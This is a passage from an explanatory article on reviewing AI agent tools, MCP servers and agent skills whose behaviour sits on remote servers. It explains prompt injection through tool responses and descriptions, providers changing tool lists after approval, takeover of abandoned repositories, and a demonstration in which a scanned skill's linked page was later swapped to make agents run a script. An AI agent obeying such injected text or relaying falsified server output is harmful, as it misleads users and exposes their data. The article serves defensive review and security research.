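# Malicious agent tools that hide their behaviour on a remote server, and the limits of code review

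## The parts of an agent tool and which of them a reviewer can see

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description, a list of arguments, and code that runs when the agent calls it. Tools let a model search a database, send an email or look up today's weather, which it cannot do by producing text alone. Companies and individual developers publish tools for other people's agents, much as they publish browser extensions, and someone has to decide which ones to allow.

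A reviewer usually starts with the tool's files. Static inspection means judging a tool by reading or scanning its files without running it, while a live test means calling the tool and observing what it returns and does. For many agent tools, the files are little more than a wrapper, which is client-side code that mainly passes requests to a remote service and returns its answers. The remote service is a server that the provider runs and the user cannot inspect. The tool's behaviour depends on the program running there, which the provider can replace at any time without changing the wrapper.

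### How an agent uses a tool

Take a hypothetical tool that reports flight delays. A small travel-data company publishes it, and an office manager is considering it for an agent that already reads the staff's email and calendars. The code fits in four lines, with a placeholder here for the server's address:

```python
def flight_delay(flight_number: str) -> str:
    """Give the current delay of a flight. Use when asked if a flight is late."""
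    reply = requests.get(PROVIDER_SERVER, params={"flight": flight_number})
    return reply.text
```

The first line holds the tool's name and its one argument, and the second holds the description. These make up the tool definition, which the model reads when it decides whether and how to use the tool. The last two lines send the flight number to the provider's server and return whatever text it sends back. *Les Dissonances*, a security analysis of agent tools by Li, Cui and colleagues, lists four parts of a tool: the name, the description, the arguments and an "entry function" that contains the main functionality. In the flight-delay tool, the entry function contains only a request to the provider's server.

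Suppose an employee asks the agent whether flight XY204 is on time. The application that runs the agent has already put the tool definition into the model's context, the text the model works from. The model picks the flight-delay tool and writes a structured request with the tool's name and "XY204" as the argument. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything itself. A regular, deterministic program does that, which Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the interpreter in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*. The interpreter contacts the tool's server, then runs the model again with the server's reply, called the tool response, added to the earlier messages. The model then either answers the employee or requests another call, so one question can take several rounds. OpenAI documents the same cycle for its own models.

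The model receives the tool's definition and responses, but never its code. A reviewer can read the code but sees only the responses produced during testing. Neither has access to the program on the server.

Nothing in this cycle forces the definition to match the code. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described as writing content to a file. It does so, but it also sends its name and the content's size to a metrics module, which could leak private information if the project is confidential. Anyone who reads the function can find the lines that send this data. But if the flight-delay company decided to record every query and sell the records, the recording would happen on the server, and the four lines above would not change.

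### Four arrangements

How much of a tool a reviewer can see depends on where its parts are. The easiest case is a tool whose code runs wholly on the user's machine. Many such tools come as MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard, created by Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The protocol's overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses "server" for the program wherever it runs, and its example of a local one is a filesystem server that a desktop application starts on the same computer. A patient reviewer can read all the code of a local server, including the packages it imports. That code changes only when the user or an automatic updater installs a new version.

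The flight-delay tool belongs to the second arrangement, a wrapper around a remote service. Li and colleagues describe this pattern in software frameworks for building agents, where the tool's code mostly relays requests to a backend that the agent cannot see. Sometimes the tool's definition is missing from the files as well. Frameworks support toolkits, which are collections of tools that often share one backend, and they can build each tool at start-up from a common template plus a name and a description. When these come from a remote server, a reviewer reads a template with a general description and may never see the text that the model will read.

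A remote MCP server does not need the wrapper. The user's side holds a configuration entry with the server's address and usually some means of logging in. The error-monitoring company Sentry, for instance, runs its official MCP server on its own platform. When the user's application connects, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns their definitions. The Model Context Protocol specification allows this list to change over time and to vary with the caller's credentials, so a reviewer's test account and an employee's account may receive different tools.

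A server can notify subscribed applications that its tool list has changed, though the protocol's overview warns that notifications may go missing. An application that receives one typically fetches the new list and updates what the model can use. The overview doesn't describe a person approving the new list at that point, though an application could add that step. Tool lists change routinely. PromptArmor, a security firm that sells monitoring of such changes, keeps a log of changes to "connectors", the name Anthropic and OpenAI give to services that users add to their assistants. Its entries from mid-2026 include a Zscaler connector that gained 122 tools and a Supermetrics connector whose permissions changed from reading data to writing it. Both are commercial products from established companies, and nothing in the entries suggests bad intent.

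The fourth arrangement involves an agent skill, a package of written instructions that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with a main instruction file and, optionally, scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads the skill's name and description at start-up, the full instructions when a task calls for them, and the remaining files only as needed. A reviewer can read the whole folder, but an instruction in it may send the agent to a web page for the current procedure, in which case the text that matters is outside the folder.

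Anthropic's *Agent Skills* warns that skills that fetch data from outside addresses are particularly risky, and that even a trustworthy skill can become harmful if something it depends on changes. Whether a skill can reach those addresses depends on the product. Skills have no network access when they run through Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code, its coding tool, they have the same access as any other program on the user's computer. In the Claude web app, access depends on the settings. A reviewer who tries a skill in one product may therefore miss a dependency that becomes active in another.

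| Arrangement | What lies in the repository | What lies elsewhere | Who can change it after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs wholly on the user's machine | The tool definition and all of the tool's own code | Imported packages, in their own repositories | The developer or a package's maintainer, through a new version that the user or an updater installs |
| Wrapper around a remote service | The wrapper and usually the tool definition | The server's program and data, sometimes the tool definition too | The provider, at any time, with no change to the installed files |
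| Remote MCP server | Often nothing; the user keeps only an address and settings | Tool definitions, program and data | The provider, at any time |
| Agent skill that sends the agent to a web page | Instructions, scripts and reference files | The text of the page | Whoever controls the page, who need not be the skill's author |

Real products mix these types. A script inside a skill can be a wrapper. A local MCP server runs on the user's machine, but it can forward every call to a web service. A server that does this belongs in the second row for most purposes.

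### Why honest developers put functions on a server

Legitimate tools also make remote calls, so a remote call is not a sign of malice. The flight-delay tool needs one because delays change by the minute, and a copy of the data shipped with the tool would be out of date before anyone installed it. Anthropic's guide to tool use lists fresh or external data, such as current prices or the contents of a database, as one of the main reasons to use a tool. The data may also be too large to ship, since a provider that covers every airline would hold a great deal of schedule and position data, and each user wants only one number from it.

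It is also good practice to keep secret keys, and the calls that use them, on the server. The travel-data company probably pays an aviation service for its feed and identifies itself with a key. If it put that key in the wrapper, everyone who installed the tool could read it and run up charges on the company's account. The software company Red Hat, in a March 2026 article on the security of agent skills, says that developers should never embed credentials in a skill, and the same reasoning applies to a wrapper.

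Updates matter at least as much. Li and colleagues observe that tools are easy to distribute and update when developers put the sophisticated functions on the backend and keep the agent's side simple. When an airline changes the format of its data, the flight-delay company fixes one server, and every customer has the fix at the next call. Some companies keep the program on the server because it is their product and they do not want to give it away.

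An office manager who rejected every tool that makes a network call would end up with an agent that cannot look up anything current. But a harmful change on the server would reach every user without anyone reinstalling the tool, just as a repair does.

### How text from a server can steer an agent

An ordinary travel website that queried the same flight-delay server would extract the number of minutes from the reply and ignore the rest. An agent's model reads the entire reply, in the same context as the employee's question and the definitions of all its other tools. If the reply gives a delay of forty minutes and then tells the agent to do something with the employee's mailbox, the model may do it. This is prompt injection, meaning text in material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction.

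Red Hat compares this attack with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which keep the command and the data apart. Language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data, and Red Hat says the industry has no standard fix. The hostile text can also come from someone other than the tool's provider. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* gives the example of an attacker planting it in a web page. An honest server that passes along other people's text, such as a remarks field in an airline's feed, could also deliver it without the operator knowing.

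Tool definitions can steer the agent too. *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 post by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, pointed out that definitions from an MCP server enter the model's context as soon as the application connects, before the agent has called any tool. Asking the user to approve each call therefore comes too late to stop a hostile description. The applications and models the firm tried, including Claude Desktop, followed an instruction planted in one tool's description while they were using other tools. Newer models may resist such instructions better, but in the July 2026 version of the protocol the application still gives the model the list of tools before the model calls any of them.

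A reviewer cannot treat every description that gives the model orders as a warning sign, because descriptions are supposed to steer the model on when and how to use the tool. Li and colleagues found popular, harmless tools whose descriptions order the model to always use them. PromptArmor reports that ChatGPT now has a field through which a connector can write instructions straight into the model's context, and that most connectors use it to help the agent use them well. Tools can also carry labels in which the provider states, for example, that the tool only reads data. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* requires such labels, but under its specification applications should distrust them unless they trust the server.

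The tool also sends information to the server, because the model fills in the arguments and the server receives them. OpenAI warns developers that a malicious remote MCP server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context. When the office manager finds the flight-delay tool, it asks for a flight number, so in normal use the company learns which flights the staff are asking about. If the definition came from the company's server, the company could later add an argument for the traveller's name or booking reference, and the model would probably try to fill it from the email and calendars it can read. In this tool the definition is in the wrapper's own file, so the company can't change it without issuing a new version, although it can change the server's reply at any time.

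## What reading the code can and cannot establish

The office manager can read the flight-delay tool's four lines in a minute and will find nothing wrong with them. How much that reading is worth depends on what the lines do with the server's reply. Let x be a request, here a flight number, and let S_t(x) be the server's reply to it at time t. The wrapper w takes the request and the reply and produces the tool response y, which the model reads:

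y = w(x, S_t(x))

S has the subscript t because the provider can change the server's program or data between calls. The files the reviewer reads contain w but not S_t.

Suppose that two companies ship the same four lines of code. One company's server reports flight delays accurately, while the other's reports false delays for one airline. A reviewer who reads only the code has to give both companies the same verdict, and either "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong for one of them. Even if the reviewer learns that a server was accurate on the day of the review, it could start reporting false delays the next day.

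The reviewer can still rely on anything that is true of the output y for every reply the server could send. In the flight-delay tool, the wrapper returns the reply unchanged, so y is S_t(x), and the reviewer knows only that it will be text. Reading w can establish more about the output only where w restricts the replies it accepts.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of candidate programs. These are the programs that a system could be running, given what an analyst knows about it, and each new piece of evidence removes some of them. The paper calls a flaw "necessary" if every remaining candidate has it and "plausible" if at least one does. It notes that source code removes many candidates but can leave uncertainty about deployment and external dependencies. The flight-delay server is an external dependency, so after an analyst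 has read the wrapper, almost any misconduct by the server is still plausible and none is necessary.

An analyst can sometimes learn a good deal about a tool without seeing its code. For example, any tool that fetches web pages brings in text written by outsiders, however the tool is coded. A program by Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to tool definitions alone and identified 94 of the 95 tools that human evaluators had confirmed as open to prompt injection through outside content. But the method assumes that the definition is truthful, so it can find weaknesses in an honest provider's tool but can be misled by a dishonest provider's false definition.

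Some tools come with no code to read. Zhang and colleagues found 18,770 active servers in the official MCP Registry, a public catalogue, and 3,007 of them (16.0%) listed a remote address but neither a package nor a source repository. Some of those providers may publish code elsewhere. For a remote MCP server, the user's own application serves as w, and it handles every provider's replies with the same general code. The office manager would learn nothing about a specific provider from reading that code.

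### The published claim about concealment

Li and colleagues made this argument about agent tools in their paper for the February 2026 NDSS security conference. They write that someone who wants a tool to falsify results can "completely hide such polluting code logic on its server side". The server prepares the altered answer and the tool relays it. The server can also examine each request before deciding whether to alter the answer. The paper mentions imported packages as another hiding place, but a reviewer who follows the imports can find code there.

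The same paper extends the claim to toolkits that load their tools' descriptions from a server at start-up. In such a toolkit, the definition also depends on t. Li and colleagues cite LangChain's integrations for the services Connery and Zapier as existing examples of tools that get their descriptions remotely, so the practice alone is not evidence of an attack. The slides for their conference talk also apply the concern to MCP tools and agent skills.

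A malicious tool can hide its behaviour on a remote server because tool frameworks let a function return whatever a server sends. Li and colleagues ran experiments on how agents treat malicious tools, but they did not measure how often code reviewers miss tools that hide their behaviour this way, or estimate how many published tools falsify results from a server.

### What the files do establish

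A reviewer can still learn from the wrapper which data leave the user's machine, where they go, which local permissions the tool uses, and in what form answers reach the model.

The flight-delay wrapper sends the contents of one argument. It does not open files or collect the conversation, but the company will also see the time and network address of each request, as the operator of any web server would. The argument is named `flight_number`, but the code accepts any text there, so the reviewer cannot tell from the code what the model will put in it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends arguments with a fixed type and bounds, which a program checks before the call runs. One added line could reject anything except an airline code and up to four digits, which would leave no room for a traveller's name. Without such a line, the user has to look at actual calls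 to see what the model sends. OpenAI's interface for remote MCP servers records the arguments of each call and, by default, asks the developer for approval before it shares any data.

The destination is a constant in the file, so the reviewer can name the host. If the code instead took the address from an earlier reply or a downloaded setting, the provider could change the destination later. Even with a constant address, the final reply may come from a different host, because the wrapper uses Python's `requests` library, which follows redirects by default. Nothing in the file limits what the company does with a flight number after receiving it.

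A local function can usually do whatever the program that runs it can do, which may include reading the user's documents. The four lines of the flight-delay wrapper only make a web request and return text. The most important thing to look for is a line that runs the server's reply as code or installs a package the server names. Such a line would let the server do anything the local program can do, and the reviewer could no longer rely on the rest of the file. The wrapper has no such line, so the reply can affect the user's files and accounts only through the model and the other tools it can call.

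When a tool's last line is `return reply.text`, the form of the answer is easy to see. In a larger tool, an outside reply may pass through many functions before it reaches the model, and automatic analysers often lose track of it. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) identifies several reasons, including the many ways MCP servers register their functions. The researchers catalogued these by hand in 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects, and found that one commercial analyser already supported mainly the simple patterns. A patient reader can still follow the reply, because every step on the user's side is in the files.

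### Two versions of the flight-delay wrapper

The existing wrapper hands the model free text, which is common practice. Zhang and colleagues report that 132 of the tools they examined, or 92.3%, passed external data to the model without sanitising it. The flight-delay tool could do with much less, because the employee's question needs only a number:

```python
def flight_delay(flight_number: str) -> int:
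    """Give a flight's current delay in minutes, or -1 if unknown."""
    try:
        reply = requests.get(PROVIDER_SERVER, timeout=10,
                             params={"flight": flight_number})
        minutes = int(reply.text)
    except Exception:
        return -1
    return minutes if 0 <= minutes <= 1440 else -1
```

The function `int` turns the reply into a whole number and fails if the reply contains anything else. The wrapper returns the number if it lies between 0 and 1,440, the number of minutes in a day, and returns −1 in every other case. For any reply s, w(x, s) is therefore one of 1,442 values. If the server sends "40" followed by an order to search the employee's mailbox, the conversion fails and the model receives −1. The reviewer can establish this limit on what the model receives by reading the wrapper, without knowing anything about the server.

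*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a general defence on this principle. The defence lets numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list pass from untrusted material to the agent that takes actions, but it blocks free text, because an instruction needs words. It also limits the length of lists, since a long series of numbers could encode a message. One test used an agent that arranges meetings by email. Hostile emails got private calendar details out of the unprotected agent in 63% of conversations. When the agent received only time slots from a fixed list, the figure fell to zero, and the agent arranged meetings about as well as before (91% against 90%). The 63% is for GPT-4o, an old model, and a current model might resist more of the emails. The zero should hold for any model, because the hostile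 words never reach the agent that acts.

Because the wrapper returns only numbers, it cannot report a cancellation or a new gate, though the developer could add a short list of permitted statuses. Other tasks depend more on free text. When Jacob and colleagues applied their method to an agent that repairs software from written bug reports, the share of bugs it fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%.

The number-only wrapper also cannot ensure that the number is true. If a flight is on time and the server sends "180", the wrapper accepts it, and an employee who relies on the answer may miss the flight. If the office manager has told the agent to rebook anyone whose flight is more than two hours late, the agent will make an unnecessary rebooking without any injected instruction. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent misinformation. The company also still receives the flight numbers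 and can keep them.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) measured how well agents cope with plausible false results. The study altered the output of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. In one example, the tool reports the right revenue figure but attaches it to the wrong store, an error that a check on the figure's size would miss. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, agents that used a GPT model solved 92% to 99% of the tasks with unaltered results. With altered results, their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. The agents could have checked the results against the tables, which were tiny, mostly under a dozen rows. The flight-delay agent's results are harder to check, because a repeated question goes to the same server. The agent would need a second source, such as the airline's own website, to notice the error.

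The restriction also has to be in code that the user controls. MCP lets a server declare an output schema, a description of how its results are structured, such as an object containing one number. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), this schema is optional. A server that declares one must follow it, but the user's application only "should" check that it does. The provider of a remote server can also replace the schema, since it is part of the tool definition.

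Even a strict schema may not limit what the model reads. The specification recommends that servers send a text copy of structured results to support older applications, and that applications pass a tool's error messages, which can be free text, to the model. In the *MCP tool results · field-visibility survey*, 10 of 19 applications gave the model only the text part of a result, and 4 gave it both parts. An application could therefore check the number in the structured part and then show the model unchecked text. The number-only wrapper avoids this because it discards the server's text and builds the response itself. The provider could still remove the check in a later version of the wrapper, but a reviewer could see that change in the files.

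### Code that is hard to analyse and code that is absent

Code review has limits for local tools as well as remote ones. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as ever returning a certain answer, unless all programs have that property or none do. A perfect scanner for harmful behaviour is therefore impossible even when all the code is local.

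Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on every program. But a reviewer has a particular program to judge, and can reject it if it is too tangled to follow. For many programs a proof is easy. For example, the argument above that the number-only wrapper returns only whole numbers from −1 to 1,440 takes a few sentences.

Many failures of real scanners have more ordinary causes. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a trial on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. Nine servers are too few to give a general detection rate, but a better parser would fix this failure. The researchers detected all seven JavaScript servers by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs.

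No such improvement helps with the flight-delay server, because the office manager doesn't have the server's program. Even a machine that could answer any question about any program it was given, which Rice's theorem rules out, could examine only the wrapper. The two companies' wrappers are identical, so the machine would give the same answers for both, although only one company is honest.

Deliberately scrambled code is a closer comparison to behaviour hidden on a remote server, since a reviewer may be unable to understand it in the time available. But the reviewer can ask the developer for a readable version or choose another tool, whereas rejecting every remote service would leave the agent without current information.

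### When the provider publishes the server's source

A provider can partly address this difficulty by publishing the server's source code. A reviewer could then look for code that stores queries, treats some customers differently or copies other people's text into replies. A user with the necessary skills could also run the program on their own machine and so control the code, though a flight-delay server would still need a live feed from someone else. If the office manager keeps using the company's server, the review supports a conclusion about S_t only if the published program is the one answering requests.

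An ordinary internet connection gives no evidence of which program a server is running. The certificate that a browser or wrapper checks when it connects shows only that it has reached the holder of a certain web address. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a post from June 2024, describes the same gap in cloud AI services. Even if a service used only open-source software, Apple's engineers write, users would have no widely deployed way to confirm that it was running an unmodified version, or to detect a later change. Apple had a reason to stress the problem, because it was introducing a service with such a check built in. The post does name exceptions, among them Intel's SGX and Amazon's Nitro attestation.

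Published code can fall behind the running service without any sign of malice. Signal, a non-profit messaging service, publishes the code of its apps and server. In early April 2021, Android Police (2021) reported that the public server code had not changed for almost a year, despite complaints from outside developers. Signal then released hundreds of changes at once, and according to XDA Developers, many dated from 2020 and 2021. Anyone who reviewed the public code in early 2021 would have read a version about a year old. Neither report describes any harm to users. Signal's apps encrypt messages before they leave the phone, so the server cannot read them, whatever program it runs. That protection comes from code on users' own devices, much as the number-only wrapper protects the agent from injected text.

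Users can check published code more easily when the code comes to their machine. *Accountable Javascript Code Delivery* (2022) describes Code Verify, a browser extension that Meta released in March 2022 for the web version of WhatsApp. WhatsApp gives the internet company Cloudflare a hash of its web code, a short value that is computed from the code and changes if the code does. The extension hashes the code that arrives in the browser and compares the result with the hash Cloudflare holds. A match shows that the user received the published version, but not that this version is harmless. The flight-delay company's server program never reaches the user, so such an extension could hash only the replies. Checking that a server runs the published code requires attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to connect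 such a statement to an audit of source code that the provider keeps secret.

Even when the right program is running, its behaviour depends on settings and data that are usually not in the repository. *Exposed by Design* (2026) argues that three large studies of MCP servers could not show how a running server enforces access controls or which settings its operator chose, because they examined only source code or registry entries. The flight-delay company could publish all its code, run exactly that code, and still give wrong answers because someone had edited the table of departure times.

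## Finding remote dependencies before approval, and what scanners report

The flight-delay wrapper contacts a single server, and the office manager can read its address in the file. Other tools depend on dozens of outside packages, pages and services, and references to them are scattered through code, instructions and installation scripts. Before approving a tool, a reviewer can collect these references in a dependency inventory, which lists everything the tool relies on outside its own files and who controls each item.

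### Drawing up the inventory

1. List every host that the code contacts. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, suggests searching the files for terms such as `http`, `requests.get`, `urllib`, `curl` and `fetch`. The reviewer then traces each call back to the source of its address.
2. List every address in the instructions, tool descriptions and reference files. An agent may open a link that a human would take for background reading. Any MCP server that the instructions mention by name belongs here too.
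3. List everything that the tool fetches at installation or while running, such as packages, scripts, settings and other skills. If the reviewer can open a fetched item, it needs an inventory of its own.
4. Write down who controls each entry, and whether they can change it without the user installing anything.

Developers rarely supply such a list. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a program to search the headers, instructions and scripts of 1,434,046 agent skills for dependencies. It found that 36.6% of the skills depended on another skill, a software package or an outside service, but only 1.4% had a header field that could declare a dependency. Outside services were the most common kind, at 22.25% of skills. On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the program found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct.

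The third step can make the list much longer. One web-design skill in the study declares no packages and only three other skills, but those three together bring in 1,754 packages. Jia and colleagues also looked for MCP services with known weaknesses. In 93.1% of cases, the skill depended on the service only through another skill, so someone who read just the top-level skill would have missed it. The program records that a skill uses a service but does not trace the service's own dependencies.

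PromptArmor's *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* gives a higher figure, 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills. Part of the difference is probably because the firm counted any outside address, including documentation links (82,084 skills) and placeholders (65,269 skills), whereas Jia and colleagues left out mentions that looked like examples. The broader count is safer for an inventory because an agent may well follow a documentation link.

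The fourth step takes the most judgement. If a skill fetches a file from GitHub, where many developers publish code, the reviewer records the account holder. GitHub's good reputation is little evidence that the file is safe, and PromptArmor found skills that fetched malicious files from public GitHub repositories.

A stranger can also take over the address a skill's files come from. The marketplaces skills.sh and SkillsDirectory have installers that send users to GitHub for these files. When a developer renames a GitHub account, someone else can sometimes register the old name and publish different files at the old address. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on the two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned repositories open to such a takeover. The true number may be higher, because the researchers checked only repositories with five or more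 stars, GitHub's version of a "like". Most of the 121 skills had few downloads, with a median of 25 on skills.sh, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the old account names to prevent takeovers and told the marketplaces. ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, is less exposed because it distributes the files itself.

### The inventory for the flight-delay tool

| Dependency | When the tool uses it | Who controls it | What the office manager can check |
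|---|---|---|---|
| The company's server | At every call | The travel-data company | Who owns the address, but not which program answers |
| Any host the server redirects to | At a call, if the server redirects it | Whoever runs that host, which the company selects | Nothing in advance |
| The `requests` library and the packages it needs | At installation, then at every call | The packages' maintainers | The code of the installed version |
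| The aviation service that supplies the data | When the server updates its data | Another company | Only what the travel-data company discloses |

The first two rows come from the same line of code. The developer could remove the second by adding `allow_redirects=False` to the request, but the tool would then stop working if the company moved its server and relied on a redirect. The third row is the easiest to deal with, because the office manager can install a fixed version and have someone read it.

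No file mentions the aviation service, so the office manager can find out about it only by asking, or by guessing that a small company does not track aircraft itself. The company could switch to a worse supplier next month without changing the wrapper.

The first row should also name the owner of the address. If the company closed and its domain registration lapsed, the next person to register the domain would receive every flight number the agent sent and could send back any answer they liked. An abandoned repository carries the same risk, except that here the new owner would take over a running service.

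The wrapper has no written instructions beyond its one-line description, so the second step finds nothing. A skill for the same job might tell the agent to look up airline codes on a web page, and that page would need a row too.

### A linked page that changed after the scan

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated what can happen when such a page changes. The Hacker News reports that AIR wrote a skill supposedly for building landing pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained no harmful code or set-up steps of its own. It directed the agent to install a software kit by following the documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. At first this address led to Google's genuine documentation.

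AIR ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, and it passed them all. The maintainers of a skill collection with roughly 36,000 GitHub stars accepted it within a few days. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. After people had installed it, the firm replaced the linked page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

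The files the scanners had approved were the same before and after the change, so scanning them again would have helped little. With an inventory of remote dependencies, a reviewer might have become suspicious at the start. It would have listed an installation step that depended on an outside page, and a domain that did not belong to Google even though the skill claimed to use Google's tool. Checking who owned the domain would have been more useful than opening the link, which would have shown the reviewer the genuine documentation and reassured them.

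AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The figure is the company's own, and AIR has a commercial interest here, since it offers a catalogue of "continuously vetted" add-ons for agents on Amazon's cloud marketplace. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* treats the figure as unconfirmed. Neither news report includes a reply from the scanners' makers.

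According to The Hacker News, Trail of Bits had got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh three weeks earlier, so the scanners' weakness does not depend on how many agents AIR reached. Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner checks one fixed package, while an attacker can keep revising it.

### Warnings about pages that a scanner cannot judge

A scanner could at least report the link, since the address is in the files, and some already do. Snyk (2026), a security firm whose audits appear on skills.sh, has a warning called "Unverifiable external dependency" for an address that the agent contacts at run time and that can control what the agent does.

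In March 2026, Snyk gave this warning to a skill that reads Anthropic's official guides to writing skills. In May, a skill named `fetch` received it because its purpose is to read web pages that the user chooses. An audit on skills.sh also gives the warning to one of Anthropic's own skills, which lets users enter the addresses of MCP servers. None of these warnings is evidence of an attack. Anthropic itself warns about skills that fetch outside content, so the warning on its skill is fair by its own standard.

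Each warning also has a risk score. The `fetch` skill, which will read any page on the internet, scored 0.90, while the skill that reads two pages of Anthropic's documentation scored 1.00. The audits don't explain the difference. The score may reflect how certain the dependency is, since the second skill always needs its pages, but it clearly doesn't measure how trustworthy those pages are. The warning belongs in the inventory, but the reviewer still has to find out who controls the address.

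Anthropic's scanner handles uncertain cases in a similar way. *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that Claude, Anthropic's model, reviews outside skills for business customers and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail". A warning means that Claude could not fully verify the skill, though users can still run it after acknowledging a caution. Anthropic says that a pass does not guarantee safety. The scan runs only when someone uploads or edits a skill, so a change to a linked page does not trigger a new one, and uploading the same files again returns the same result. The scanner does not cover MCP servers, so it would not examine the flight-delay tool if it were offered as an MCP server.

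### When several scanners examine the same skills

A marketplace could run several scanners in the hope that one catches what another misses. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works on ClawHub by comparing three scanners' results for the latest public version of 67,453 skills, as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so they know the systems well but are not independent.

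VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about seventy antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. A static analyser searches for patterns such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess what a skill instructs an agent to do and how much access it requires. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and the static analyser 4,434, but SkillSpector flagged 32,856, almost half of the total.

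Koc and colleagues measure the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The static analyser and SkillSpector had the highest overlap:

3,511 ÷ 33,779 = 10.4%

All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner.

The 10.4% overlap makes SkillSpector and the static analyser look further apart than they are, because SkillSpector flags many more skills. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static analyser did, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills. VirusTotal and the static analyser offer a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They had only 586 flagged skills in common, an overlap of 6.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects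 for chance agreement, is 0 when two scanners agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.045 to 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of the skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of these and SkillSpector only 6.8%, because much of the evidence was in bundled code. But SkillSpector gave its highest score, 100, to a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files. ClawHub's review found that skill clean. The score reflected how much access the skill has, which the user may be happy to grant.

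These comparisons show how often the scanners agree, but not which of them is right, because a language model produced nearly all of ClawHub's final verdicts. For *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people with software security experience labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they differed. The study's three scanners were VirusTotal, a static analyser and one based on a language model. They caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that the two people thought needed review, after the results were weighted to represent the pool of 276 skills from which the sample came. "Needed review" is a much lower bar than "malicious", and the pool may not resemble the rest of ClawHub.

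Scanners can sometimes find a remote channel that a developer failed to explain. In the study by Koc and colleagues, ClawHub marked a skill that controls Roku television devices as suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its documentation did not make clear. The skill comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, and the researchers regard it as genuine. They also say that none of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs. VirusTotal's reputation check can identify a server that someone has already reported, but it would have no information about a new company's flight-delay server.

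### What the surrounding repository adds

Scanners may also raise false alarms because they look at a skill apart from the project it belongs to. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself, but less so inside a well-documented password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this in a survey of 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub.

The marketplaces' scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

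The researchers next selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser, which used the language model GPT-5.3, rated high-risk. They sampled 3,000 pairs of skills and repositories and could download 2,887. A language model then read part of each repository and assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Of these 2,887 pairs, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

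The 0.52% is a share of the combinations that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. It also doesn't correct the 46.8% figure, which comes from ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues left ClawHub's skills out of this step because those skills had no GitHub repository to examine. Two researchers checked a small sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign, which supports the view that many alerts are false. But the model received at most 100 lines from each of three code files, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could build a repository that looks innocent.

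Neither of these large studies measures hidden server behaviour, because neither called the remote services and checked whether their answers were true. The scanners and the repository analysis would treat the honest and the dishonest flight-delay company alike, since both could publish the same wrapper and documentation. Neither the 0.52% nor the 46.8% is therefore evidence about whether remote services are honest.

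### How likely an alert is to be true

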